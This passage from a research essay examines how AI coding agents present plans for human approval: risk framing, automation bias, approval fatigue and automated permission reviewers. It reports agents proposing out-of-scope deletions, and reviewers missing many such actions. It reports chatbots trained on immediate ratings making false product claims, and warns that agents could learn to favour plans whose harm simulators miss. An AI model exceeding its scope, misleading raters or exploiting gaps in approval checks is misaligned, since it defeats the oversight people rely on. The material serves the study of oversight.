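Hirt and Markman got better results in their own experiments, where they asked people to explain either one possible outcome or two before judging what would happen. Explaining a second outcome reduced the bias towards the first, even when the second wasn't its opposite, apparently because people then began to think of further possibilities. The size of this effect depended on how plausible the second outcome seemed, so an approver may benefit more from a believable account of a two-hour outage than from a far-fetched catastrophe. But these participants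 had to explain the second outcome, and someone who skims ten rollouts may do much less thinking.

### One disastrous run in ten

Suppose one of the ten rollouts for the migration ends in permanent data loss. One in ten suggests a 10% risk when the actual risk is 2%, and the description of the loss in that run may push the approver's estimate further from the truth.

Tversky and Koehler's *Support Theory* (1994) explains why. According to the theory, people attach probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves. The judged probability of a hypothesis $H$ against an alternative $A$ is

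$$P(H,A)=\frac{s(H)}{s(H)+s(A)}$$

where $s$ is the strength of the evidence that each description brings to mind. Spelling out the ways in which $H$ could happen usually increases $s(H)$, and spelling out $A$ increases $s(A)$.

For example, suppose an approver gives "something goes wrong" a strength of 1 and "the migration works" a strength of 9, and so puts the risk at 10%. If the request instead says "the copy is corrupted, the disk fills up or a password has expired", and each of these has a strength of 0.7, the total is 2.1 and the judged risk rises to $2.1/(2.1+9) \approx 19\%$, although the plan hasn't changed. The effect is weaker when people judge frequencies, which is another reason to print counts beside the runs.

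The formula is only an approximation. It implies that people's estimates for two exhaustive alternatives add up to 100%, but Idson, Krantz and colleagues found sums above and below that in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*. A designer can't use the formula to work out how much a description will sway an approver.

In the ten-run display, the description of the disastrous run might include how the copy became corrupted, how the check caught it and why the backup wouldn't restore. If the descriptions of the other nine include only that the shop was back by 2 a.m., failure gets most of the detail. Success gets most of it if those nine descriptions include every successful step and the tenth is just "data lost". Giving every run the same fields and about the same length would reduce this imbalance, but causes of failure that don't appear in any of the ten runs would still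 get too little attention.

Strong emotions can also make people less sensitive to how likely an outcome is. In a 2001 experiment, Rottenstreich and Hsee asked people what they would pay to avoid a chance of losing $20 or of getting a short, painful but harmless electric shock. When the chance rose from 1% to 99%, the median payment rose from $1 to $18 for the loss of money, but only from $7 to $10 for the shock.

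Heard and Rakow (2022) found a milder version of this effect in *Examining Insensitivity to Probability in Evidence-Based Communication of Relative Risks*. They gave 85 students identical risk graphs, labelled either as lung cancer from smoking or as car crashes from speeding. Ratings rose with the level of risk under both labels, but less steeply for cancer. In a second study, 100 people got the figures as a graph, a table or a single sentence. Only the group that read a sentence was clearly less sensitive to risk for cancer than for crashes. But the difference between the formats was not statistically significant, and the study was too small to show reliably whether graphs or tables help.

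Permanent data loss could provoke a similar reaction in the person responsible for the database. With the point values used earlier, a 2% chance of loss was reason enough to refuse or change the migration. If the chance were 0.2% and that of an outage still 8%, the expected value would be

$$0.918 \times 1 - 0.08 \times 2 - 0.002 \times 100 = 0.558$$

and the plan would be worth approving. An approver who reacts to the loss but not to its probability would refuse both plans.

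Printing the true frequency beside the run may not fully solve this. Betsch, Haase and colleagues (2015), in *The narrative bias revisited*, studied people who received both statistics and stories about single cases. Their probability estimates mostly followed the statistics, but the stories strongly affected how risky the choice felt, and that feeling best predicted what people intended to do. So an approver could correctly report a 2% risk and still decide based on the story. The story could usefully prompt them to test the backup, but it could also lead them to refuse a plan whose risk is acceptable.

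### What a narrative does well

Despite these biases, a narrative gives an approver things that a probability can't. Tversky and Kahneman accept that scenarios can stimulate the imagination, show that an outcome is feasible and help set bounds on its probability, but they object to using scenarios as the main way to estimate it.

A narrative also shows how the plan is supposed to work, and so where someone could change it. In the original narrative for the migration, the agent will restore the backup if it finds corrupted data. An approver who knows the backup is untested can spot the problem without seeing a failed run. One narrative also takes far less time to read than ten runs.

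Tešić and Hahn note that people find simple explanations easier to believe, which makes simplicity a risk as well as a benefit. A short account with one cause and one fallback may be persuasive because it leaves out important complications.

A request could keep most of these benefits by pairing the expected course with one serious failure and stating how often each occurs:

> On **about 90 nights in 100**, I copy the tables at 1 a.m., check the copy and switch the shop over by about 2. On **about 2 nights in 100**, the copy is corrupted and the backup won't restore, so the shop permanently loses its data. Nobody has tested this backup. I can test it first and migrate on Sunday instead.

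The request should offer "test the backup first" as a choice alongside approval and refusal, because a second story doesn't always lead people to investigate. Litchfield and Fan (2007), in *Sequential and simultaneous multiple explanation*, asked people to explain why employees at a burger chain were stealing food. Giving more than one explanation made people more willing to delay action and look for information, but having several good explanations could also make them feel they needed no more data. An approver who has read both accounts may likewise feel well informed and approve the migration without asking for the test.

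## Experiments on people checking AI plans and advice

An approver who feels well informed may stop looking for problems. Psychologists have long studied a related tendency called automation bias, in which people accept a machine's output, or miss what it omits, because they trust the machine to be right. Recent experiments test whether people catch more of an AI's mistakes when they get more information about its advice. Most of them use single answers rather than plans, but they help explain when extra information is useful to people and when it only reassures them.

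### Acting on wrong advice and missing what the machine missed

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring software, quotes Mosier and colleagues' definition of them. A commission error is following a machine's wrong advice, and an omission error is overlooking a problem because the machine didn't detect it. An approver makes a commission error by accepting an agent's false statement that the backup works. It is an omission error if the request never mentions the backup and the approver doesn't think to ask about it.

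Parasuraman and Manzey's review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) found both errors in novices and experts, and in individuals and teams. Training and instructions did not prevent them. The review also describes complacency, which sets in when people have to monitor a machine while doing other work, as many approvers do. PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology* cites a 2012 review by Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, among other work, as suggesting that people are less prone to automation bias when they are confident in their own decisions.

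Wrong AI advice can have a large effect even on specialists. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Wrong suggestions cut the share of correct ratings from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. Someone who has approved ten of an AI agent's migrations, all of which went well, is in a similar position when the eleventh plan has a flaw.

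### Explanations and stated confidence

One remedy is for the AI to explain its advice, so that people can spot bad reasoning. Bansal, Wu and colleagues compared explanations with simply showing the AI's stated confidence in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020). They recruited 1,626 people online to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer logic questions from the US law school admission test. The AI was about as accurate as people working alone. In most earlier studies, the AI had been much more accurate than people, so anything that made people agree with it would have raised their scores.

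On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence were right 89% of the time, and those who also saw an explanation of the answer were right 88% of the time. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on the other two tasks either. On the beer reviews and the law school questions, explanations helped people when the AI was right but made them less accurate when it was wrong. On the book reviews, explanations helped even when the AI was wrong, perhaps because most people could easily see its mistakes.

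Bansal and colleagues also tried showing people an argument for the second most likely answer whenever the AI was unsure. People then agreed with the AI less often on those questions, but they were no more accurate, because they still had to find the right answer themselves. A rollout that ends badly could have the same weakness if it makes an approver suspicious without showing what to change.

People's opinions of a display were a poor guide to its value. On the law school questions, 63% of those who saw such expert-written arguments found the AI's help useful, compared with 45% of those who saw only its confidence, but the two groups were about equally accurate. Approvers might likewise find rollouts helpful without making better decisions.

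The AI's stated confidence is the closest thing in these experiments to a summary probability, and it was hard to improve on. But for the reviews, Bansal and colleagues had first adjusted the AI's confidence scores to match how often it was right. An agent's estimate of a "2% risk of data loss" may not have been adjusted this way.

### Making people think first

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, suspected that people rarely study each explanation and instead form a general impression of whether the AI is competent. In their experiment, 199 people looked at photos of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. The AI picked the wrong ingredient in a quarter of the meals. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to make their own choice first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to ask for the suggestion. The table shows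 what happened when the AI was wrong:

| Group | Found the right ingredient | Followed the AI's wrong choice |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | – |
| Suggestion and explanation shown immediately | 8% | 64% |
| Had to choose, wait or ask first | 27% | 48% |

When the AI's advice was wrong, making people pause or choose first reduced the harm, but they still did worse than with no AI. Across all meals, both groups with AI found the right ingredient about 56% of the time, compared with 42% without it. One version of the immediate display also stated the AI's confidence when the AI was unsure, but this made no significant difference.

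An approval request could use this idea by asking the approver to name the riskiest step before showing any forecast. Approvers might dislike this. In the experiment, people who trusted and liked a design more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. When participants had to choose the best replacement as well as the right ingredient, the improvement was clear only among people who enjoy demanding mental work.

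### When checking is cheap

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that people weigh the effort of checking against what they gain from it. If checking an explanation takes as much work as doing the task alone, many will accept the AI's answer.

Vasconcelos and colleagues ran an experiment using mazes with four possible exits. An AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some people also saw the AI's path drawn on the maze, and whenever the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall. The researchers compare the drawn path to showing how a chess game might continue after a suggested move, which makes it very similar to a rollout.

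In the first study, with 340 people, the path made no difference on small and medium-sized mazes. On the largest (50 by 50 squares), people who saw the path accepted fewer wrong exits. Later studies varied how hard the path was to check. A written list of directions ("left, up, right, up") is harder to follow than a drawn line, and explanations reduced wrong acceptances more when they were easier to check. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when a correct one paid more.

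The trade-off can be written as a rough formula. Suppose an approver thinks that a plan has a flaw with probability $q$, that a check taking $c$ minutes would find the flaw with probability $d$, and that a missed flaw would cost $L$ minutes of repair work. The check is worth doing if

$$q \times d \times L > c$$

Suppose an approver thinks 5% of plans are flawed, a 20-minute check would catch half the flaws, and a missed flaw wastes ten hours. The check would save an average of $0.05 \times 0.5 \times 600 = 15$ minutes, less than the 20 it takes, so the approver skips it. If a table of rollouts shows the state of the backup in its own column and shortens the check to two minutes, the check becomes worthwhile. But if the approver also sees ten clean runs and concludes that only 0.5% of such plans are flawed, the expected saving falls to 1.5 minutes, and the approver skips the shorter check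 too.

The approver might be right to be more optimistic. Ten clean runs rule out a flaw that would have appeared in every run, but they are no evidence against a flaw the world model can't represent, and in that case the 5% shouldn't change. The maze experiment avoided this problem because the drawn path always revealed the AI's mistake. But a world model that omitted a wall would draw a clear path straight through it.

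The test for rollouts is therefore whether they make a flaw easier to find or only make the plan look well examined.

### Reviewing an agent's plan before it runs

He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025), in *Plan-Then-Execute*, studied people working with an agent that first writes a plan and then carries it out. The 248 participants each did six everyday tasks in a simulated environment, such as paying a credit card bill, setting an alarm and planning a trip. About half could edit the plan before it ran. Separately, about half could check and correct each action as the agent carried it out. This made four groups, including one that could do neither. The table shows how often three of the tasks ended correctly:

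| Task | What was wrong | Neither | Edited plan | Checked actions | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two currency trades | The plan put both trades in one step, so the agent made only one | 0% | 10% | 0% | 13% |
| Changing an alarm | Nothing in the plan | 95% | 75% | 89% | 82% |
| Trip to Japan | The plan was correct, but the agent often chose an unsuitable itinerary | 6% | 3% | 23% | 22% |

In the currency trades, 80% to 89% of the people who couldn't edit the flawed plan said they trusted it to give a correct outcome, although it failed every time. Few of those who could edit it fixed the problem. The plan for paying the credit card bill also counted as flawed, and most people trusted it. This was more reasonable because the agent working alone still got the right result 78% of the time.

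Editing also damaged good plans. He et al. rated the plans from 1 to 5, and the average fell from 3.8 to 3.6 or 3.7 when people could edit. Neither editing plans nor checking actions significantly changed the overall rate of correct results, and neither made people better at telling when to trust the agent. The bonus for a good plan or result was only five pence, so people had little reason to check carefully. The agent also ran on GPT-3.5, which is now several generations old. A better agent would produce more good plans, so reviewers would have fewer flaws to fix and more chances to make a good plan worse.

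In two of these tasks, a rollout could show a problem that was hard to see in the plan. A simulated run of the currency task would end with one trade instead of two, and a run of the trip task would show the itinerary the agent chose. The people who checked each action saw that itinerary, and correct results rose from at most 6% to more than 20%. But over three-quarters still ended up with a wrong trip, so showing people a concrete result is not enough if they don't compare it carefully with what they asked for. A display could make that comparison easier by listing each requirement beside the simulated result.

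He and colleagues suggest a similar approach, in which the agent first simulates the whole plan and people look at the outcome before deciding whether to step in. He and Lim later developed this into their proposal for approval requests.

### Rating advice after seeing its consequences

Companies often train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare answers, and training makes the preferred kind of answer more likely. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out in *RLHS* that this method has a weakness, because raters have to guess how advice will turn out and the advice itself influences their guess. A shopping assistant that falsely says a television has 8K resolution can earn a good rating before the television arrives.

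Their alternative, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), shows the rater a simulated aftermath first:

1. A customer who needs a certain feature asks a chatbot about three products. Only the chatbot can see the full details.
2. The customer buys one product or none.
3. A world model simulates what happens next. For example, the customer discovers that the television lacks 8K.
4. A rater compares two such conversations, knowing how each turned out, and picks the better one.
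5. Training makes the chatbot more likely to behave as it did in the preferred conversation.

During training, a language model served as the customer, the rater and the world model. Training with ordinary feedback raised simulated satisfaction but made the advice worse for customers, while training with simulated hindsight improved both.

The method depends on keeping the simulation independent of the chatbot's claims. In simplified notation, a rater without hindsight judges advice by

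$$\mathbb{E}_{s \sim b(\cdot \mid z)}\,[U(s, z)]$$

where $z$ is the rater's state of mind after the conversation, $b$ is what the rater believes about the state of the world $s$, and $U$ is how well things turn out if the customer acts on the conversation. The chatbot can raise this score by changing the rater's beliefs. Hindsight replaces those beliefs with the world model's estimate $P$, based on its own information $w$:

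$$\mathbb{E}_{s \sim P(\cdot \mid w)}\,[U(s, z)]$$

If the world model never receives the conversation as input, the chatbot can't influence $w$ and gains nothing by exaggerating. The world model may still make mistakes, but the chatbot's words don't cause them.

For an approval request, the simulator should therefore receive the agent's commands but not its assurances. If the agent writes "I have tested the backup" and the simulator treats this as fact, every rollout will include a working backup. The protection is weaker for plans than for shopping advice because an agent chooses its actions as well as its words, so training it to win approval could teach it to favour plans whose harm the simulator fails to predict.

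Liang and colleagues then tested two trained chatbots on 200 people, who shopped for products and rated the service before and after learning whether their purchase met their needs. In the table, benefit runs from −1 for buying something unsuitable to 1 for buying the cheapest suitable product, and regret is the rate at which people wished to undo their purchase:

| Chatbot trained on | Rating before (out of 5) | Rating after (out of 5) | Benefit | Regret |
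|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Ratings after a simulated aftermath | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

Before learning the outcome, people rated the two chatbots almost equally, although one gave much worse advice. An approver who reads only an agent's narrative may also struggle to tell a good plan from a bad one. But people in this test learned the true outcome only after making a purchase, and they saw no simulated consequences before choosing. The test is therefore good evidence for using simulated consequences in training, but only indirect evidence that they would help someone decide.

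### Judging behaviour that has not happened

In another training method, ReQueST, people judge simulated behaviour before an agent acts in the real environment. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, describe these steps:

1. Record what happens when an agent or a person acts in the environment, and train a world model on the recordings.
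2. Use the world model to create hypothetical runs.
3. Ask a person to label each moment of a run as good, unsafe or neutral.
4. Train a reward model, which predicts the person's labels, and create new runs that test it. Repeat until the person is satisfied with its predictions.
5. Let the agent plan its actions with both models.

The method doesn't choose runs at random. It looks for a run $\tau$ that maximises

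$$J(\tau) + \lambda \log p(\tau)$$

where $J$ measures how informative the run would be, $p$ is how likely the world model considers it, and $\lambda$ sets the importance of realism. Reddy and colleagues use four versions of $J$. They look for runs where the reward model is least certain, runs it scores highest, runs it scores lowest, and runs unlike any that the person has already seen. The high-scoring runs are there to catch mistakes that the agent would otherwise exploit.

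In a simple navigation task, the reward model learned to recognise every unsafe position, and the agent never entered one. Agents trained with the comparison methods failed 75% of the time. Programs that gave correct labels stood in for people in these experiments, so the results don't show whether a human could judge such runs.

Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, tried the method with real people. The agent had to collect apples in a 3D arena without falling off the edge. Contractors spent 160 hours exploring the arena to provide data for the world model. Judging the simulated behaviour took only ten hours, with one contractor in each of two rounds. For each of 700 short clips, the contractor drew a curve showing how well the agent was doing from moment to moment. The method led to 3 to 20 times fewer falls during training than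 a standard method, and most of the remaining falls happened while the contractors were exploring.

People can judge simulated behaviour well enough to teach an agent to avoid a danger, at least when the danger is easy to see in a video, like the edge of an arena. An untested backup is not easy to see this way. Judging also takes time, and people needed about 90 seconds for a clip of 50 frames.

ReQueST also suggests a way to choose which rollouts an approver reads. A run that the agent rates as a complete success can reveal a misunderstanding, such as the agent counting a night as successful even though the shop lost an hour of orders. Such a run would need a frequency label, as a worst-case run does.

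RLHS and ReQueST both collect feedback for training, where one careless label among hundreds changes the model very little and the labelling itself has no real-world effects. But when a person approves an agent's plan, the agent carries it out, so a single careless approval can let it delete a database.

### A trial of the three forms

None of these experiments compared what people approve when the same agent's plan is presented as a probability, a narrative or a set of rollouts. A trial could do this by randomly assigning approvers to one of the three forms, using plans already tested in a disposable copy of the system. A fourth group should see only the plan, because people in the meal experiment caught more of the AI's errors when they had no AI advice.

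The researchers would plant flaws in some of the plans, and these flaws should differ in how visible they are in the rollouts:

| Where the flaw appears | Example | How an approver could find it |
|---|---|---|
| In every run | The agent forgets to copy the table of gift cards | By reading any one run closely |
| In a few runs | The copy is corrupted and the backup is unusable | By reading several runs, or the probabilities |
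| In no run | A supplier's system still reads the old database, and the simulator doesn't include it | From a briefing that every approver receives |

The flaws that appear in none of the rollouts would show whether reading rollouts falsely reassures people. If people who read rollouts miss these flaws more often than people who read probabilities do, the rollouts are making the plan look better examined than it is.

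A designer could choose among the three forms by testing each one as an agent would normally write it. Finding out whether the format itself matters would require a second version of the test, in which all three forms contain the same facts.

Detection should count only if the approver refuses the plan or asks for a change that fixes the flaw. Changes that make a sound plan worse, as many edits did in the study by He and colleagues, should count as errors. A standard way to combine detection with false refusals of sound plans is

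$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

where $H$ is the share of flawed plans that people catch, $F$ is the share of sound plans they wrongly refuse, and $z$ converts each share to a position on the normal curve. Suppose people who read probabilities catch 60% of flawed plans and refuse 20% of sound ones, while people who read rollouts catch 80% and refuse 40%. Both groups have a $d'$ of about 1.1. The rollouts have made people more suspicious, but no better at telling good plans from bad. That could still be worthwhile if a missed flaw costs far more than a needless refusal, but a designer could probably get the same effect more cheaply with a stronger warning.

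If each person judged one flawed plan, the trial would need about 170 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 65% in the share who notice the flaw. Detecting a smaller rise would take many more people. In the experiments on reviews, law school questions, meals and mazes, the AI was wrong on 16% to 35% of questions, and such frequent errors may have kept people alert. At least one version of the trial should make flaws rare, as they would be with a good agent.

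Finally, the trial should record how long people take. Seeing ten rollouts might help only because approvers spend five minutes on the decision instead of one. To rule this out, some of the people who read probabilities should have to spend five minutes looking through the plan before they decide.

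## How people treat approval prompts in daily use

In most experiments on checking AI, mistakes were common and the participants' task was to find them. At work, approval requests interrupt other tasks, and nearly all of them are harmless. Published figures from companies that make coding agents, on how people respond to these requests, suggest that few people would read ten rollouts attached to each one.

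### Commands and plans

Approval fatigue is the decline in attention to approval requests as they accumulate. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and by August the published figure was 97%. Giri and Raina (2026), in *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro*, reported a rate of 97.1% over one week for Amazon's coding agent Kiro.

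A high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading. If 97% of commands are harmless, a perfectly careful person would approve 97% of them. People's accounts of their own habits are better evidence. Of the 16 people in a study for *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), three said they read prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to make prompts go away. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers. Among those who carefully checked most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely.

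Many people turn the prompts off. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed. The Decoder reports that new users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, rising to more than 40% after roughly 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often than new users do, at 9% of steps compared with 5%, so they haven't stopped supervising. But an interruption comes after the agent has started, which may be too late to prevent a deletion. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80 of them, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt showed a command without making its effect clear.

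Users reject 39% of plans, but a rejection may only be a request for changes. Anthropic's documentation lists one option for rejecting a plan, "No, keep planning", which lets the user tell Claude what to change. Someone who asks for two revisions and then approves has rejected two plans out of three without wanting to stop the work. If users eventually approve a version of every plan, a 39% rejection rate means about two requests for changes for every three approvals.

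The changes may not concern risk either. Developers in the survey stepped in when agents misunderstood the task, chose an unsuitable approach or changed more than requested. A user who rejects a plan because it relies on the wrong software library may have read it closely without considering whether the backup works. In the experiment by He and colleagues, few of the people who could edit a flawed plan fixed it.

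The 39% shows that people engage with plans, but not that they catch dangerous ones. Their engagement is still a reason to attach rollouts to plans rather than to single commands, because someone reading a plan has already set aside some time and can respond by changing it.

### One dangerous command among ordinary ones

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to find out whether people would stop a dangerous command. The testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. Auto mode, Claude Code's automated check, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

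Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This looks like approval fatigue, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people, and those who click fastest may be more likely to reach 50 prompts. Fatigue within the session can't be the main reason testers approved these commands, because about 83% of those who saw one early also approved it. They may already have had a habit of approving prompts, or not known what to look for.

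Adding the testers' judgement to the automated check would have helped very little. Auto mode let 116 of the commands through, and testers refused six of those, so the two together would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937.

The study probably makes people look more careless than they are at work. The testers had no code or data of their own at stake, and someone who believes an environment is disposable can reasonably approve almost anything in it. They judged single commands, so the result can't be applied to plans. Anthropic also published the figures to explain why it was making auto mode the default. It compared sessions from real use that its safety systems had flagged, and found severe harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. That comparison is weakened because many users choose their own mode and may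 do different work in each.

People do much better when they expect danger. Wauters (2026), in *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, analysed 409,000 decisions from a browser game in which players approve or deny an agent's commands against the clock. About 34% of the commands were threats, and players knew to expect them. They missed a third, while Anthropic's testers missed 86%. The game differed from the study in many other ways, but the gap is what one would expect if people look harder when threats are common. Players also became too suspicious, and blocked a routine command for clearing old build files 45% of the time.

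### Browser warnings and clinical alerts

People got used to warnings long before AI agents arrived. Digital Applied's *Should Your AI Agent Ask First or Act First?* (2026) cites Akhawe and Felt's 2013 study of 25.4 million browser warnings. Chrome users clicked through 70.2% of warnings about website security certificates, while Firefox users clicked through about a third. In both browsers, users clicked through no more than about a quarter of malware and phishing warnings. One difference between the browsers was that Firefox remembered accepted sites by default, so its users saw fewer repeat warnings.

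Clinicians also dismiss many of the warnings that hospital software gives about dangerous prescriptions. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues, found that clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of alerts. Many of those alerts weren't worth acting on, so the override rate is ambiguous in the same way as the 97%.

*Tiering Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts by Severity Increases Compliance Rates* (Paterno et al., 2009) compared two hospitals whose alerts came from the same database. Doctors accepted all of the most severe alerts at the hospital whose software ranked alerts by severity, compared with 34% at the hospital where all alerts looked alike. This was largely because the ranking software didn't let doctors continue without accepting the most severe alerts.

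Agents can likewise ask less often and make the serious requests stand out. One way to ask less often is to automatically approve commands that run inside a sandbox, a closed-off environment that limits what a command can reach. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites a figure from Anthropic that this cut the number of prompts in Claude Code by 84%.

### Automated reviewers and unstated limits

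A second model can review whatever the sandbox doesn't cover. In Anthropic's March tests, its reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. For example, a reviewer might treat a request to tidy up a set of code changes as permission to overwrite the project's history.

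Auto mode's reviewer did far worse in independent tests that used deliberately ambiguous requests. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, April 2026) found that 81% of the actions auto mode should have stopped went ahead. This was partly because auto mode didn't review edits to files inside the project, and agents could do the same damage through those edits. Of the actions that the reviewer did see and should have stopped, it let 70.3% through.

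In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested newer versions of three reviewers on the same 128 tasks and found that they approved 54% to 93% of out-of-scope actions. In one task, a user asked the agent to delete old experiment files. The agent proposed deleting a colleague's files too, and the reviewer approved this. When the request stated that only the user's own files could be deleted, the reviewer blocked the same action.

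Yang and colleagues then added a sentence of this kind to every request and had the reviewers judge the same recorded actions again:

| Reviewer | Out-of-scope actions approved, original request | With limits stated | Permitted actions blocked, original request | With limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

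Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke rules that were not in the request or in anything the agent had read. A careful person who didn't know those rules would have missed them too. The requests were deliberately ambiguous, so the rates aren't estimates for ordinary work. The added sentences came from the answer key, and a busy user would write less complete ones.

More information about the files and programs involved didn't make up for requests that left out the limits. In a test shared across ten model settings, reviewers missed 58% of out-of-scope actions when they lacked details such as who owned each file, and 59% when they had them. Once the requests stated the limits, the same details cut the misses from 9% to 1%. Rollouts could have the same problem, because a simulated run may show a colleague's files disappearing but can't show whether anyone objects.

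The approver can set limits on what an agent may do when approving its plan. When Yang and colleagues had the agents redo every task with the limits stated, none proposed an out-of-scope action. A plan-level approval request could therefore include the question "What must this not touch?", and a reviewer could check each later action against the approver's answer.

Past approvals are a poor substitute for stated limits. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues built a model that predicted people's data-sharing decisions with 85.1% accuracy. But people approve 97% of command prompts, so a model that always predicted "yes" would be 97% accurate without blocking any commands.

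### The attention budget

Reading written accounts of ten rollouts takes two and a half minutes at 15 seconds each. People currently spend far less time on an approval request. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day. Those who had to approve all 18 of its actions took 142 seconds in total, or about 8 seconds per action.

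The table compares that pace with reading ten rollouts, and with reading the 149 that give a 95% chance of seeing a 2% outcome at least once:

| What the approver reads | 5 requests a day | 100 requests a day |
|---|---|---|
| A short prompt (8 seconds) | 40 seconds | 13 minutes |
| Ten rollouts | 12.5 minutes | 4 hours 10 minutes |
| 149 rollouts | 3 hours 6 minutes | 62 hours |

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, or four hours a day over a five-day week. Ten rollouts for each of 100 requests would take more than that time, while ten for each of five requests would take about 5% of it.

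Suppose also that one request in 1,000 is dangerous. An approver who handles 100 requests a day would see a dangerous one about every ten days, after nearly 42 hours of reading. Few people would keep reading that carefully, and few employers would pay for the time.

In about 13 minutes a day, a person can either look quickly at 100 approval requests or read ten rollouts for each of five plans. Quick looks seem to catch so little that reading the rollouts is probably the better use of the time, as long as something else handles the other 95 requests. Summarizing each rollout in one line of a table would save time but leave out most of what happened.

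### Who should read the rollouts

One way to stay within the budget is to show rollouts only for plans that are hard to undo. The database migration is clearly hard to undo, but other cases are less obvious. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a standard command that clears out old build files and rebuilds a program. In one project it deletes only files the computer can regenerate, but in another it deletes the source code and its history, because the project's own settings define what "clean" means.

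Yan tested a language model that sorted software tools by consequence, such as spending money or deleting something, based only on their descriptions. When Yan simulated users forbidding whole categories, the model let through 14% of the tools it should have blocked. A designer who relies on such sorting should treat unclear cases as hard to undo, so that a mistake leads to two and a half minutes of reading instead of a lost database.

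Rollouts shown only on demand take up none of the approver's time until they are opened, but most people probably wouldn't open them, just as few doctors reran the simulation of opioid treatment. Even information already on the screen often goes unread. In Wauters's game, the command that players missed most often was one that ran a script sending data to an outside server. Players approved it 65% of the time, even though the script's text was in the log just above the prompt. A button that opens the rollouts would mainly help approvers who already suspect a problem.

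The remaining option is to give the rollouts to an automated reviewer, which can go through thousands of them and pass on only the doubtful cases. *Shall We Approve?* contains the closest test. In 102 tasks, a project's own tool secretly deleted or overwrote a protected file. Each task had a harmless twin with the same request and command. The same reviewer judged them with different information:

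| What the reviewer saw | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation and the command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus effects predicted by a model | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus effects observed in a trial run | 7.8% | 1.0% |

The middle row is the better guide to rollouts from a world model, because those rollouts are predictions. Predicted effects prevented most of the harm, but they left the reviewer too unsure to approve many of the harmless tasks. If it had passed every blocked action to a person, that person would have had to review 62 of every 100 harmless requests, which is over two and a half hours of rollouts. Everyday commands should raise fewer doubts than these unfamiliar tools did.

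The trial runs took place in an isolated copy of the project, which the system restored if the reviewer said no. Claude Code's auto mode allowed a command that was supposed to migrate a database but also deleted three of its tables. The reviewer with the trial run's results saw the database shrink from 32 to 20 kilobytes and blocked the command. The agent then made a backup and ran only the migration script. But a trial run requires a copy of everything the command affects, and a single run would usually miss a loss that happens 2% of the time.

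A reviewer can cut the number of approval requests enough to make rollouts practical. During Amazon's internal use of Kiro's reviewer, about 30% of actions went to the reviewer, which passed about 2% of those to the user. That is roughly six requests and 15 minutes of rollouts per 1,000 actions.

People may still approve what the reviewer passes on. In another of Yan's groups, a model handled eight of the 18 actions and left ten to the person, including all seven that went beyond the assigned task. People took about 12 seconds over each prompt instead of 8, yet they approved 46% of those seven, compared with 40% in the group that decided everything. Not all of these approvals were mistakes, since some people may have been glad to have the agent call the airport to confirm a flight. But each prompt described the action in the same words whether or not a model had flagged it as doubtful.

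A reviewer that passes a case to the approver should therefore give its reason, which can come from the rollouts. For the database migration, it could report how many simulated nights ended in permanent data loss and that every loss involved the untested backup.

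## How accurate AI-generated rollouts are

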